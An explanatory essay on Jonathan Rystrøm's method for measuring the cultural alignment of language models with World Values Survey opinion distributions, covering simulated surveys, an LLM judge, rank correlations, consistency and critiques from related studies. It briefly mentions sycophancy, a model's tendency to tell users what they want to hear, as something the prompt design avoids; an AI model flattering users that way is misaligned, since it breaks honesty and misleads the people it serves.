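# Jonathan Rystrøm on measuring the cultural alignment of language models

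## How does Rystrøm measure whether a model reflects a culture's values?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can converse in many languages, but a model that writes good Danish may still describe marriage, religion or government as an American would. This would be unsurprising, because many leading developers are American companies, they train their models mostly on English text, and they often employ American crowd workers to rate the answers. "Cultural alignment" usually means the match between a model's output and the opinions of some group of people. Researchers have mostly tried to measure it by giving models questionnaires written for humans, though it is disputed whether this works.

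Jonathan Rystrøm is a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute. Reuben College's profile *Jonathan Rystrøm* lists a bachelor's degree in cognitive science from Aarhus University, a master's in social data science from Oxford, and work as a consultant helping Danish companies adopt language models. Rystrøm began doctoral research in October 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Jonathan Rystrøm*, and studies "socio-technical evaluation", meaning ways of assessing what AI systems do once people use them.

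In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) ask whether models that get better at a language also come closer to the values of the people who speak it. ("!=" means "does not equal" in programming.) They posted a preprint in February 2025 with tests of six models, then published a revised version covering nine models at a workshop in Varna, Bulgaria, in September. The method is nearly the same in both versions, but the results differ.

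### Alignment as a matter of proportions

Rystrøm and colleagues treat cultural alignment as the degree to which a model reproduces the distribution of opinions in a particular population, over a wide range of topics. People within one country disagree about almost everything, so "Danish values" cannot mean a single set of answers, but countries differ in how opinion divides. In the workshop paper's example, about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with close to 40% of Americans. A model that wrote good Danish but portrayed Danes as split 60% to 40% on abortion would be reproducing the American figure.

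They reduce each topic to two sides and call the share of people in favour the topic's value polarity score. This gives a list of scores for a population, one per topic, and a similar list for a model's answers. They compare the two lists using a Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on how each list ranks the topics from most to least supported. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

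The human list comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), a large international opinion survey, in its joint 2017–2022 release with the European Values Study. Interviewers questioned adults in 92 countries, with samples that represent each country by gender, age, education and religion. Each record includes a country and a language, so Rystrøm and colleagues can group the same answers into "people in Brazil" or "speakers of Portuguese" and compare a model with either group. It is harder to determine what such answers can capture and which of these populations should be the standard.

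### What was wrong with asking directly

The obvious alternative is to give the model the questionnaire. In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did roughly this for five countries, using the Hofstede Culture Survey, a 24-question instrument for comparing national cultures. They rewrote the questions in the third person to avoid giving ChatGPT an identity, with prompts that begin with phrases like "For an average Chinese". Rystrøm and colleagues are therefore a little loose in describing such work as surveying the model like a regular participant.

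The objection still applies after the correction, because each question still produces one answer that stands for a whole nation. When Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT how important time for personal life is to the average Japanese person, it answered 1 ("of utmost importance") in English and 3 ("of moderate importance") in Japanese. Neither number shows how opinions vary within Japan, since a country where everybody answers 3 has the same average as one split evenly between 1 and 5.

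Cao and colleagues then converted the answers into Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and power distance (roughly, how far people accept hierarchy). Four questions feed each dimension, through a formula of this form:

S = λ₀(Q₀ − Q₁) + λ₁(Q₂ − Q₃) + C

Here the Qs are scores on the four questions, the λs are fixed multipliers and C is a constant. Rystrøm and colleagues object that the formula was calibrated for humans. Combining four answers into "individualism" makes sense if those answers correlate, as they supposedly do among people, but a model's answers might correlate differently or not at all. They criticize earlier studies for assuming that the formula applies to models, though their workshop paper contains no test showing that it fails.

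The conversion also leaves few data points to correlate. Cao and colleagues compared ChatGPT with each country on just six dimension scores. Their best match from a single prompt was with the United States, a rank correlation of 0.70 with a p-value of 0.12. If there were no relation, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in eight. None of their single-prompt correlations reached the conventional 5% significance threshold. Keeping the topics separate provides many more data points.

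Other researchers specify the culture in the prompt. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, simulated existing surveys from Egypt and the United States, prompting in both Arabic and English. Rystrøm and colleagues cite them for the practice of describing a persona to the model, such as an 85-year-old Danish woman. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, also used models to simulate responses, mostly in English. The workshop paper objects that real users seldom state their nationality or age before asking for something. Persona prompts therefore test whether a model can imitate a culture on request, not how it behaves by default.

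The two methods can give very different results. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) also used Hofstede's dimensions and tried both, asking in the native language and telling the model to "act as" a person from the culture. On the ninth question in their table of answers, the average was 3.00 in Arabic and 1.00 when they told the model to act as an Arab. I think either can be the right measurement, depending on how people use the model. A company that writes "our customers are Egyptian" into its chatbot's instructions needs to know how well the model imitates Egyptians, but someone in Cairo who types a question without such instructions gets the model's default answers.

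More direct questions, such as "Do you support X?" or "What proportion of people support X?", also have problems. The workshop paper by Rystrøm and colleagues identifies three, drawing on *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). Models agree too readily, so a model can appear to favour whatever the questioner names. The questions bear little resemblance to what people really type. The answers also vary too little to compare with a population in which opinion is divided.

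In an earlier solo audit, *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), Rystrøm had already compared shares of answers instead of single answers. The audit examined Delphi, a model built to judge whether statements are ethical. Delphi gives probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neutral", and Rystrøm read its output as a prediction of the percentage of Americans who would say yes. The human figures came from ISideWith, a website that matches users to political parties. Alignment with a group was 1 minus the gap between the group's "yes" share and the model's. Delphi's alignment with Democrats was 0.11 higher than its alignment with respondents overall, and its alignment with Republicans was 0.14 lower. The audit already used machine-made rewordings of each statement, because small changes of wording can change a model's answer. But most chatbots answer in prose without giving a percentage, so the later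 paper needed another way to get one.

### From survey answers to scores

Rystrøm and colleagues first select WVS questions whose answers show support or opposition. They keep items with an agree/disagree or rating-scale format and drop those with several unordered options. The topics in the preprint include whether divorce is justifiable, whether men make better political leaders than women, and whether a government may monitor all email.

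They then code each person's answer as 1 if it indicates support and 0 if it does not, reversing the items whose scales run the other way. For a population P and a topic q, the value polarity score is a weighted average:

VPS(P, q) = Σ wᵢAᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over the people in P who answered q. Aᵢ is person i's answer, coded as 1 or 0, and wᵢ is the weight the survey's organisers assign to that person to correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents. Suppose four people have weights 1, 1, 2 and 1, and the fourth doesn't answer. If the first and third are in favour and the second is against, the score is (1 + 2) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.75, whereas an unweighted count would give two thirds.

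### The simulated survey

To get opinions from the model, Rystrøm and colleagues use a base prompt, given in the preprint, that describes a researcher who "interviews 10 representative citizens" about a topic. They request a short, plausible summary of each interview as a numbered list. Ten invented citizens can express a range of opinions, which a single answer would not show. The researchers also hope to avoid sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, by never asking for the model's own view. The task is only partly more realistic than a questionnaire, because few people ask a chatbot for ten imaginary interviews either.

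The wording of the prompts needs to vary, or the result may reflect one particular phrasing. For the preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo write ten versions of the base prompt and five of each topic. For instance, "Men make better political leaders than women do" became "Men are more competent political leaders than women". The researchers checked by hand that the new topic wordings kept the meaning. With 35 topics (the preprint's table lists 32), this makes 35 × 5 × 10 = 1,750 possible prompts, from which they sampled 300. They also used gpt-3.5-turbo to translate the English prompts into Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and checked the translations.

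The prompts never name a country, so language is the only cultural cue. The method assumes, for example, that a prompt in Danish comes from a Dane. English and Portuguese are spoken in several countries, and Rystrøm and his coauthors deliberately leave the country ambiguous to see which population the model defaults to. In the workshop paper, they also check that language affects the answers, and report that a model's answers agree less between languages than within one.

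Each model received 300 prompts per language. Rystrøm and colleagues removed responses that were in the wrong language or lacked the list of interviews, which left between 111 and 299 for each model in each language. If spread evenly over the 35 topics, that is about three to nine simulated surveys per topic. In preliminary trials, versions of LLaMA and Mistral either failed to follow the instructions consistently or replied in English whatever the language of the prompt, so the method only suits models that follow instructions fairly well.

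### Labelling the answers

The simulated interviews are prose, and somebody has to decide which side each citizen is on. Rystrøm and colleagues give this job to an LLM judge, a second language model. In the workshop paper it is OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which replaced an older judge from the preprint. The judge receives the topic, along with one sample statement in favour and one against, and labels each citizen's answer "pro", "con" or "null", the last meaning neither. The model's value polarity score for that response is then

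pro / (pro + con)

In the paper's example, seven simulated citizens are pro, one is con and two are neither. The score is 7/8 = 0.875 rather than 7/10, because undecided citizens are excluded. Human respondents who pick the middle of a scale are instead counted as 0 under the preprint's coding rule, because they have not given an affirmative answer. On questions with a middle option, this difference could raise the model's scores relative to the population's.

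To validate the judge, Rystrøm and colleagues labelled 200 statements by hand. The judge agreed with them on 91%, which is good for a three-way label, and the value polarity scores had a mean absolute error of 4.5%. The agreement may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because they revised the prompt and the choice of judge until they were satisfied with the performance, and they do not describe a separate set of statements held back for a final test.

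### From scores to a correlation

Five topics with invented numbers are enough to show the last step.

| Topic | Population's score | Simulated citizens: pro, con, neither | Model's score | Population's rank | Model's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy is a good system | 0.93 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.889 | 1 | 2 |
| Divorce is justifiable | 0.78 | 7, 1, 2 | 0.875 | 2 | 3 |
| Confidence in the United Nations | 0.55 | 9, 1, 0 | 0.900 | 3 | 1 |
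| The death penalty is justifiable | 0.25 | 3, 6, 1 | 0.333 | 4 | 4 |
| Accepting a bribe is justifiable | 0.02 | 0, 10, 0 | 0.000 | 5 | 5 |

When no two topics tie, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a topic's two ranks and n is the number of topics. The differences here are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Most of the loss comes from the United Nations, which the simulated citizens trust far more than the real ones do.

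Rystrøm's older measure, 1 minus the average gap between the shares, would give this model about 0.88. The two measures respond to different errors. If the model's scores were all half the population's, the rank correlation would be 1 because the order would be unchanged, but the older measure would be lower because it counts every gap.

Small differences in scores can also greatly affect a ranking. The model's top three scores are within three percentage points of each other, which is less than the judge's average error. If the judge relabeled the one simulated citizen who opposes democracy as "neither", the score for democracy would rise from 8/9 to 8/8, democracy would move to first place, and the correlation would rise from 0.7 to 0.9. With about 35 topics and several simulated surveys for each, a single label has much less influence.

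## What can survey answers capture, and whose values should be the standard?

A high correlation in Rystrøm's test means that a model's imaginary citizens rank topics in roughly the same order as real people do. This could be evidence about the model's estimate of what people think, its own stance, or how it behaves when someone wants help with an essay. These can differ. For example, a historian can describe what Danes think of the monarchy, hold the opposite opinion, and still write a fair encyclopedia entry about it.

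The prompt in the workshop paper requests interviews with representative citizens, so the answer is most naturally read as an estimate of other people's opinions. Yet Rystrøm and colleagues write that the prompt reveals a model's "latent opinion distribution", meaning one that is present but not directly visible. That sounds like a claim about the model's own stance. They don't ask for the model's own view because they want to avoid flattery, but this also leaves them without direct evidence of that view.

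Their phrase is partly justified. The prompt names no country, so the model has to supply its own idea of "citizens", which may show what it treats as normal. But this is still a default picture of other people. They also conclude that models could do better at matching "human cultural values and behaviours", although the only behaviour the test observes is writing imaginary interviews. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model's sampled answers, its probabilities for each answer option and the percentages it reports should not be treated as interchangeable. Simulated survey results are another measure that should also be kept distinct.

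### Watching models write, and asking Danes

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measures how language models behave in one common use, writing assistance. The researchers extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates from 1.77 million opening prompts in five collections of real chatbot conversations. The templates keep the users' spelling ("write me a poeem about"). Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which makes 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

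For their own tests, they used 1,000 of the templates and eight models that were current in November 2024, and collected five responses per prompt. One of the eight, Llama-3.1-70B, also rated each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. With neutral wording, at least half of each model's responses received the same label on more than 70% of the issues. For GPT-4o-mini, this was true of 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those it leaned clearly for or against.

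Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, using ISideWith, the website that Rystrøm's earlier audit of Delphi also used. They scored each issue from −1 (everyone against) to 1 (everyone in favour). On average, the models' scores were about 0.3 away from Democrats' and about 0.8 away from Republicans'. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, but the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. I would be careful with such gaps because the models' scores are based on shares of texts. A model that wrote a mildly critical essay every time would score −1, so it could look extreme even though each essay was mild.

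GPT-4o-mini rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion. A simulated survey using the same model might still give the correct share of Americans who oppose abortion, and the two results would not conflict. IssueBench and the workshop paper both include OLMo-2 models, so it should be possible to check how closely a model's simulated survey answers match the views in its essays, at least in English.

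In *DAKULTUR*, Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had native Danish speakers judge models' answers. Over two months, 63 participants wrote prompts that require some understanding of Danish culture, such as whether one can serve herring on French bread, and accepted or rejected the answers. They rated 1,038 answers from three models, all adapted from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Two of the models were trained to follow Danish instructions using translated examples, and participants accepted 14% and 15% of their answers. The third, SnakModel, was also trained on native Danish text, and participants accepted 42% of its answers.

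Participants usually rejected answers for wrong or incomplete facts and almost never for bad Danish, which supports the suspicion behind Rystrøm's title that fluency and cultural competence are separate. But they also avoided political and moral topics, which make up much of Rystrøm's list. A model could know the facts about Denmark and still be wrong about what Danes think of divorce. The participants were also not a national sample, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues advertised mainly at universities and colleges.

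### What the score leaves out

Rystrøm's score discards the strength of feeling that the survey records. Someone who thinks divorce is always justifiable and someone just past the midpoint of the scale both count as 1.

The rank correlation then discards the level of support. Suppose 90%, 60% and 30% of a population support three topics, while 50%, 20% and 10% of the model's imaginary citizens do. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1, even though the levels of support differ by an average of about 33 percentage points.

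The score can miss the paper's own example, the gap between Danish and American opposition to abortion. A model that gave the American figure for Denmark would lose points only if the error changed abortion's rank among the topics. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that correlation with survey percentages cannot establish that the frequencies match. Rystrøm and colleagues define alignment as reproducing a distribution, but their score is a weaker test because it compares only rankings.

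Ranks do have one advantage, which is that they stay the same if treating undecided humans and undecided simulated citizens differently raises all the model's scores by a similar amount. Reporting the average gap alongside the correlation would have addressed both problems.

A model can match a survey's overall percentages perfectly and still be wrong about groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the groups' percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right. Similarly, a simulated survey could get the number of religious Danes right but be wrong about which Danes are religious.

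### Why it is hard to tell which country a model matches

Rystrøm and colleagues compared the countries in their study with each other. The Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves rather than their ranks, were all positive and mostly between 0.7 and 0.95. People in very different countries condemn bribe-taking and approve of democracy, so the answers of a model that has learned only this common ordering of issues will correlate fairly well with those of every country.

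Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.70 with Denmark's, and the model resembles a second country only to the extent that Denmark does. Its expected correlation with the second country is then 0.70 multiplied by the correlation between the two countries. If the countries correlate at 0.95, the result is 0.665, only 0.035 below the model's correlation with Denmark. With 35 topics, this gap has a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual large-sample formula, so a different selection of topics could easily reverse it. If the countries correlate at 0.7, the expected correlation is 0.49, and the gap of 0.21 is about twice its standard error.

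More prompts would make the model's scores less noisy, but they wouldn't add topics. A better remedy might be to subtract each topic's world average from the scores before correlating them. This would remove much of the ordering that countries share and leave what is distinctive about each one.

Training on the survey can also blur the differences between cultures. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate add-on modules for ten cultures using WVS data, then tested every module on recognising offensive text from every culture. If the training had taught each module something specific to its culture, the Korean module, for example, should do best on Korean text. For each culture, they divided the score of its own module by the best score any module achieved, then averaged the results. A value of 1 means that every culture's own module achieved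 the best score on that culture's text.

The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.76 when trained on WVS data alone and 0.89 when the training also included NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the social norms that apply to them. The gains were smaller for Gemma-2-9B (0.81 to 0.83) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.92 to 0.94). Qwen's high score with WVS data alone suggests that survey training doesn't always homogenise. Detecting offensive text is also quite different from reproducing opinions, so these results are weak evidence against using the WVS as a measuring instrument. They are better evidence that survey answers alone don't teach a model how to act. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite older psychological research on the gap between people's stated attitudes and their behaviour, which would limit even a model that had learned the survey perfectly.

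### Limits of the survey as a standard

Both versions of Rystrøm's paper concede that answers may not be comparable across countries, and cite a 2016 article by José Alemán and Dwayne Woods on this question. A translated question may mean something slightly different, or people in different countries may use a ten-point scale differently, and either could look like a difference in values.

In the preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues add that the method works only for countries in the survey, and that the national level "may be too simplistic". Using smaller groups would help with the second problem, but each group would have fewer respondents, making its score less certain. The interviews also date from 2017 to 2022, so a model that correctly reflected a later change in opinion would score lower.

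### Country, language or world

Rystrøm and colleagues compare each model with three kinds of reference population, and each kind implies a different answer to whose values count.

Comparing a model's answers to Danish prompts with the answers of people in Denmark treats the user as a member of the Danish public. This is reasonable for Danish, which is mostly used in one country, but it fails for a Dane who writes in English. It also leaves open which country's answers to compare with the model's answers to English prompts.

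Pooling all speakers of a language avoids having to choose whose values to use as the standard. In the workshop paper, Rystrøm and colleagues cite Havaldar and colleagues, who argue that people who write in a language expect culturally appropriate answers in it. But a single standard for Portuguese speakers may describe none of them, because Brazil and Portugal have distinct patterns of values. Brazil also has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, but pooling would count the two about equally if the survey interviewed similar numbers in each and the weights don't correct for population.

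The global comparison includes everyone surveyed, but only in the countries that took part. It suits a model that has no information about its user, and it assumes that answers to a question in Danish should not favor the views of people in Copenhagen over anyone else's.

None of these is the right choice in every case. A public service in Denmark has good reason to use the country as its standard, while a company releasing one Portuguese chatbot worldwide might care more about the worst match among Portuguese-speaking countries than about the match with their average.

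### Should a model mirror public opinion?

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 78% of a population thinks divorce is justifiable, the model should give that answer about 78% of the time. It has Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable ideas, if it presents all the reasonable answers. It has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a requested perspective, such as that of a conservative Catholic.

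Rystrøm's measure is closest to distributional pluralism, an idea the paper credits to Sorensen and colleagues. But its proportions come from imaginary people inside a response, while the definition concerns how often the model itself gives each answer. Its score is also based on the order of the topics, whereas Sorensen and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between whole distributions.

The choice of prompt language is also partly a form of steering, because it acts as a faint instruction. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats cultural alignment as a popular use of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani propose testing steering by checking whether the instruction moves the model closer to the target group. Rystrøm and colleagues report that answers differ more between languages than within one, which shows that the model's answers shift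 but not that they get closer to the target group's.

Mirroring a population is easiest to justify when someone wants to know what that population thinks. Researchers use models to pilot surveys and simulate groups, and a model that attributes American opinions to every country is wrong for this purpose. Matching a distribution also preserves minority views better than always giving the majority's answer, since a view held by 20% of people appears about 20% of the time.

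The case against matching a population's opinions is that common opinions can be harmful, and a model that matches them will repeat the harmful ones in proportion. One of Rystrøm's topics is whether men make better political leaders than women. In a country where most people think they do, a simulated survey should report that accurately, but a model shouldn't rely on that opinion when helping a party choose candidates. Sorensen and colleagues add that a general chatbot has no obvious target population, and that random variation is unwelcome in settings such as customer support. I think these objections mostly concern how a model behaves, and they give no reason to want its estimates of public opinion to be wrong.

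Ordinary chatbot training may also work against distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after this training on multiple-choice opinion questions. Gemma 7B's distance, where 0 means identical distributions, rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan. Sorensen (2025) later found in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that instruction tuning reduces both distributional alignment and steerability, but that models without it follow instructions poorly. Rystrøm's prompt only works on models that follow instructions, so it may exclude some of the models that would reproduce opinion best.

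### How the method fares on construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks and drew up a checklist with eight recommendations. The judgments below are mine, based on the main text of both versions of Rystrøm's paper.

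| Recommendation | Does the method meet it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the phenomenon | Mostly | There is a clear definition and a formula, but one score pools family, politics, religion and other areas. |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Partly | The authors validate the judge and account for inconsistent answers. Estimate and stance remain mixed. |
| Use representative items | Partly | The national samples are representative and the prompts vary in wording, but the topics are those with two clear sides. |
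| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Mostly | The authors name the survey's weaknesses and explain their recoding. They don't compare results with the original question format. |
| Prepare for contamination | No | There is no test of whether models have memorised published survey results. |
| Use statistical methods | Yes | The regressions include uncertainty estimates, and the authors chose the number of prompts with statistical power in mind. |
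| Analyse errors | Little | Results appear by model and language, but not by topic. |
| Justify construct validity | Partly | The authors defend their task against earlier methods, without checking it against realistic use. |

This is a better record than many benchmarks have. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity.

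How much the missing contamination test matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. WVS results are public, so a model's training data may have included the fact that most Danes accept divorce. This is legitimate knowledge if the score measures the model's estimates of public opinion, although memorised figures might not carry over to questions outside the survey. Memorised figures would be a serious confound if the score measures the model's own "latent" opinions.

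The missing topic breakdown would be the easiest to fix. A correlation of 0.6 could come from small errors on every topic or from a few large ones on a topic such as religion, and a developer would respond differently to each. Checking the score against realistic use would take more work. Researchers could give the same models Danish versions of the IssueBench prompts and ask a representative group of Danes to judge the resulting texts. If models with higher correlations also wrote texts that Danes found more fitting, that would be much stronger evidence that the score measures cultural alignment in use.

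## How consistent are a model's answers, and how does noise change the score?

Suppose a model simulates ten Danes discussing divorce, and eight of them approve. A slightly reworded prompt on the same topic might produce only five who approve. This variation lowers a model's correlation with survey results even if the model is right on average. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore measure it and try to separate it from cultural alignment.

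### How they measure self-consistency

Self-consistency is the correlation between repeated rounds of a model's value polarity scores on the same topics. In the workshop paper, Rystrøm and colleagues use a Spearman correlation and adjust it for the LLM judge's mistakes, which make a model look less consistent than it is. If the same judge labelled both rounds, the standard correction divides the observed correlation by the judge's reliability. With a reliability of 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.45 would become 0.50. The preprint uses a Pearson correlation and doesn't describe an adjustment for the judge's mistakes.

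For comparison, they resampled the human answers in the WVS and correlated the resulting scores. Both versions of the paper report correlations between 0.66 and 0.84. The models' correlations were generally lower, even in English, and the gap was larger in other languages.

The human values are surprisingly low for a national survey. If each resample contains n people, the expected correlation between two resamples is roughly

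r = V / (V + (m(1 − m) − V)/n)

where m is the average score across topics and V is the variance between topics. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation between topics is 0.2 to 0.3. Resamples of 1,000 people would then correlate above 0.99, while resamples of ten people would correlate at about 0.66 to 0.85. Neither version gives the size of the resamples in its main text, but the published range is about what groups of ten would produce. That would be a sensible match for a simulated survey of ten citizens. It would also mean that the benchmark is the steadiness of ten random people, which is far below that of national opinion.

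### Is rewording a prompt like resampling people?

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, distinguish two kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different versions of it. Rystrøm's measure for models mixes the two, because the wording changes between responses and each response is a new random sample. Resampling people tests neither kind, because each person answers once and only the selection of people changes.

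The models therefore face a harder test. The preprint's rewordings of "Men make better political leaders than women do" include "The political arena is better suited for men than women", and some people would agree with one statement but not the other. A fairer human benchmark would give different wordings to random halves of a sample.

Part of the gap would probably remain. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared models' survey answers with known patterns in how people answer, and found that every model changed its answers significantly after trivial edits that don't affect people. But those models are now old.

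### The case that cultural alignment is mostly an artefact

Researchers already knew that a model's apparent opinions depend on the prompt. For *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) collected 156,240 responses from six models to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. They used 420 prompt variations, combining 20 instructions with 21 demographic options. Llama 3 mostly agreed with the statements when it had to pick an option, but disagreed more when it could answer freely. Naming a political orientation, gender or class in the prompt often changed the results significantly, while naming a country did not.

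Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) applied this concern to cultural alignment in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions they found in earlier work.

The first is stability, meaning that alignment shouldn't depend on changes that don't affect a question's meaning. They took 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries, then reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. They also had models choose one letter from each of 600 pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect size of 0.770 on preferences for long-term over short-term orientation, but only 0.015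 on power distance.

The second is extrapolability, meaning that alignment on a few issues should predict alignment on others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries using some of Hofstede's six dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those from all six. When they used few dimensions, the match was close to chance for both human and model data.

The third is steerability. When they told models to answer as people from a given country, the average distance between a model and a human population was 6.14 times the distance between two human populations. Prompts optimised on human answers reduced this to 1.94, so the answers of people in another country were still closer, on average, than the model's.

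They also showed how one design choice can create a finding. When GPT-4o was forced to choose between saving lives in different countries, it appeared to value some nationalities more than others. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. Even so, they write that their work doesn't show that such evaluations are "fundamentally invalid".

### What averaging can remove

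The workshop paper replies that its method uses aggregate distributions instead of individual answers, varies the prompts, and controls for consistency. This is a good answer to part of the stability objection. A simulated survey has no list of options to reorder, and Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, found that option order is the largest source of instability. They tested four model families on value and opinion questions, including WVS items, and measured how often a model's answer matched its most common answer across versions of a prompt. The average was 0.888 when they paraphrased the prompt and 0.328 when they reordered the options.

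Averaging also helps with the noise that remains. If one round has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k rounds:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging five rounds that each have a reliability of 0.4 gives a reliability of 0.77, but five rounds may still be too few for a precise score. When Libovický (2026) compared Llama 3 with American WVS data in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, the average squared gap stabilized only after about 100 complete questionnaires. Most earlier studies Libovický reviewed used between one and ten. Rystrøm's three to nine simulated surveys per topic contain 30 to 90 imaginary citizens, but citizens invented in the same response are unlikely to be independent of each other.

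Averaging answers over many prompts cannot remove a bias that all the prompts share, such as the effect of a friendly tone. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from the WVS and its European counterpart. For each model and question, they added the variation across random seeds to the variation across 30 prompts, and divided the total by the variation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so a single answer is often a poor guide to how one model differs from another. An average over the 30 prompts would be much steadier. But friendly and combative tones both tended to shift the models in the same direction on a map of world cultures, and the largest shift, for Mistral-7B, was comparable to the distance between some countries.

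Rystrøm's prompts all set the same task, so any bias from that task remains in the results. Leaving neutral citizens out of the score can also distort every round in the same way. If eight citizens are neutral and two are in favour, the topic scores 1.0. Leaving out the neutral citizens is a milder version of the forced choice that misled researchers about GPT-4o.

The reply is weaker against the other two objections. Covering about 35 topics from several areas of life is better than covering a few dimensions, but it can't show that the result extends to other topics. Steerability is mostly a separate issue, because Rystrøm's prompts never ask a model to represent a named country.

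### The regression

To separate capability from consistency, Rystrøm and colleagues fit a linear mixed-effects regression. In slightly simplified notation, the workshop version is

CAᵢ = αⱼ + βₗCᵢ + γ(f,l)Mᵢ + εᵢ

For observation i, CAᵢ is cultural alignment, Cᵢ is self-consistency and Mᵢ is multilingual capability. βₗ is the effect of consistency in language l, and γ(f,l) is the effect of capability for model family f in that language. The intercept αⱼ allows model j to be better or worse aligned than the other terms predict. The regression treats these intercepts as draws from a normal distribution, which accounts for repeated measurements of the same model. εᵢ is the remaining error.

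The preprint reports a single consistency coefficient of 0.62 for all languages. The workshop paper estimates one for each language, ranging from 0.405 to 0.723. If these coefficients use consistency's usual scale, a model with consistency 0.1 higher would have a predicted alignment score 0.04 to 0.07 higher, given the same family, language and capability.

The preprint's abstract calls self-consistency "a stronger predictor" of alignment than multilingual capability. The workshop paper's abstract drops this sentence, although its text still stresses the strong effect of consistency. Dropping it was wise, because the size of a coefficient depends on the scale and spread of its variable. One of the workshop paper's capability coefficients, 0.44 for the OLMo models in Danish, also falls within the range of the consistency coefficients.

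### Why steadier answers score higher

Some effect of consistency follows from arithmetic. Random error weakens a correlation, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(model reliability × human reliability)

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, and it is only approximate for rank correlations. Suppose the true correlation between a model's scores and a population's is 0.8 and the human data have a reliability of 0.81. If the model's reliability is 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.81), or about 0.46. If its reliability rises to 0.8, the observed correlation rises to about 0.64, so the model appears much better aligned even though its underlying values haven't changed.

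In this invented case, alignment rises by 0.19 as consistency rises by 0.4, a slope of 0.47. This is within the workshop paper's range of 0.4 to 0.7, so attenuation alone could produce coefficients of about the reported size. But if each alignment score used the average of five rounds, the two correlations would be about 0.63 and 0.70, and the slope would fall to about 0.18. The reported coefficients would then need a further explanation, such as more consistent models also representing public opinion more accurately.

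Dividing each alignment score by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities would be more direct, and in the example it would return both models to 0.8. The regression instead subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of consistency, which only approximates a multiplicative relationship.

### What the control takes away

If capability itself makes answers more consistent, controlling for consistency leaves out part of capability's effect on alignment. For example, if a more capable version of a model is 0.2 more consistent and the consistency coefficient is 0.5, the added consistency raises alignment by 0.1. If capability adds another 0.05 in other ways, the total improvement is 0.15, but the regression attributes only 0.05 of that to capability.

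This figure is right if the other 0.10 is attenuation, but too low if the model's answers have become more consistent because it has learned more clearly what Danes think. The regression can't distinguish these cases, so it would help to report the capability coefficients with and without the control.

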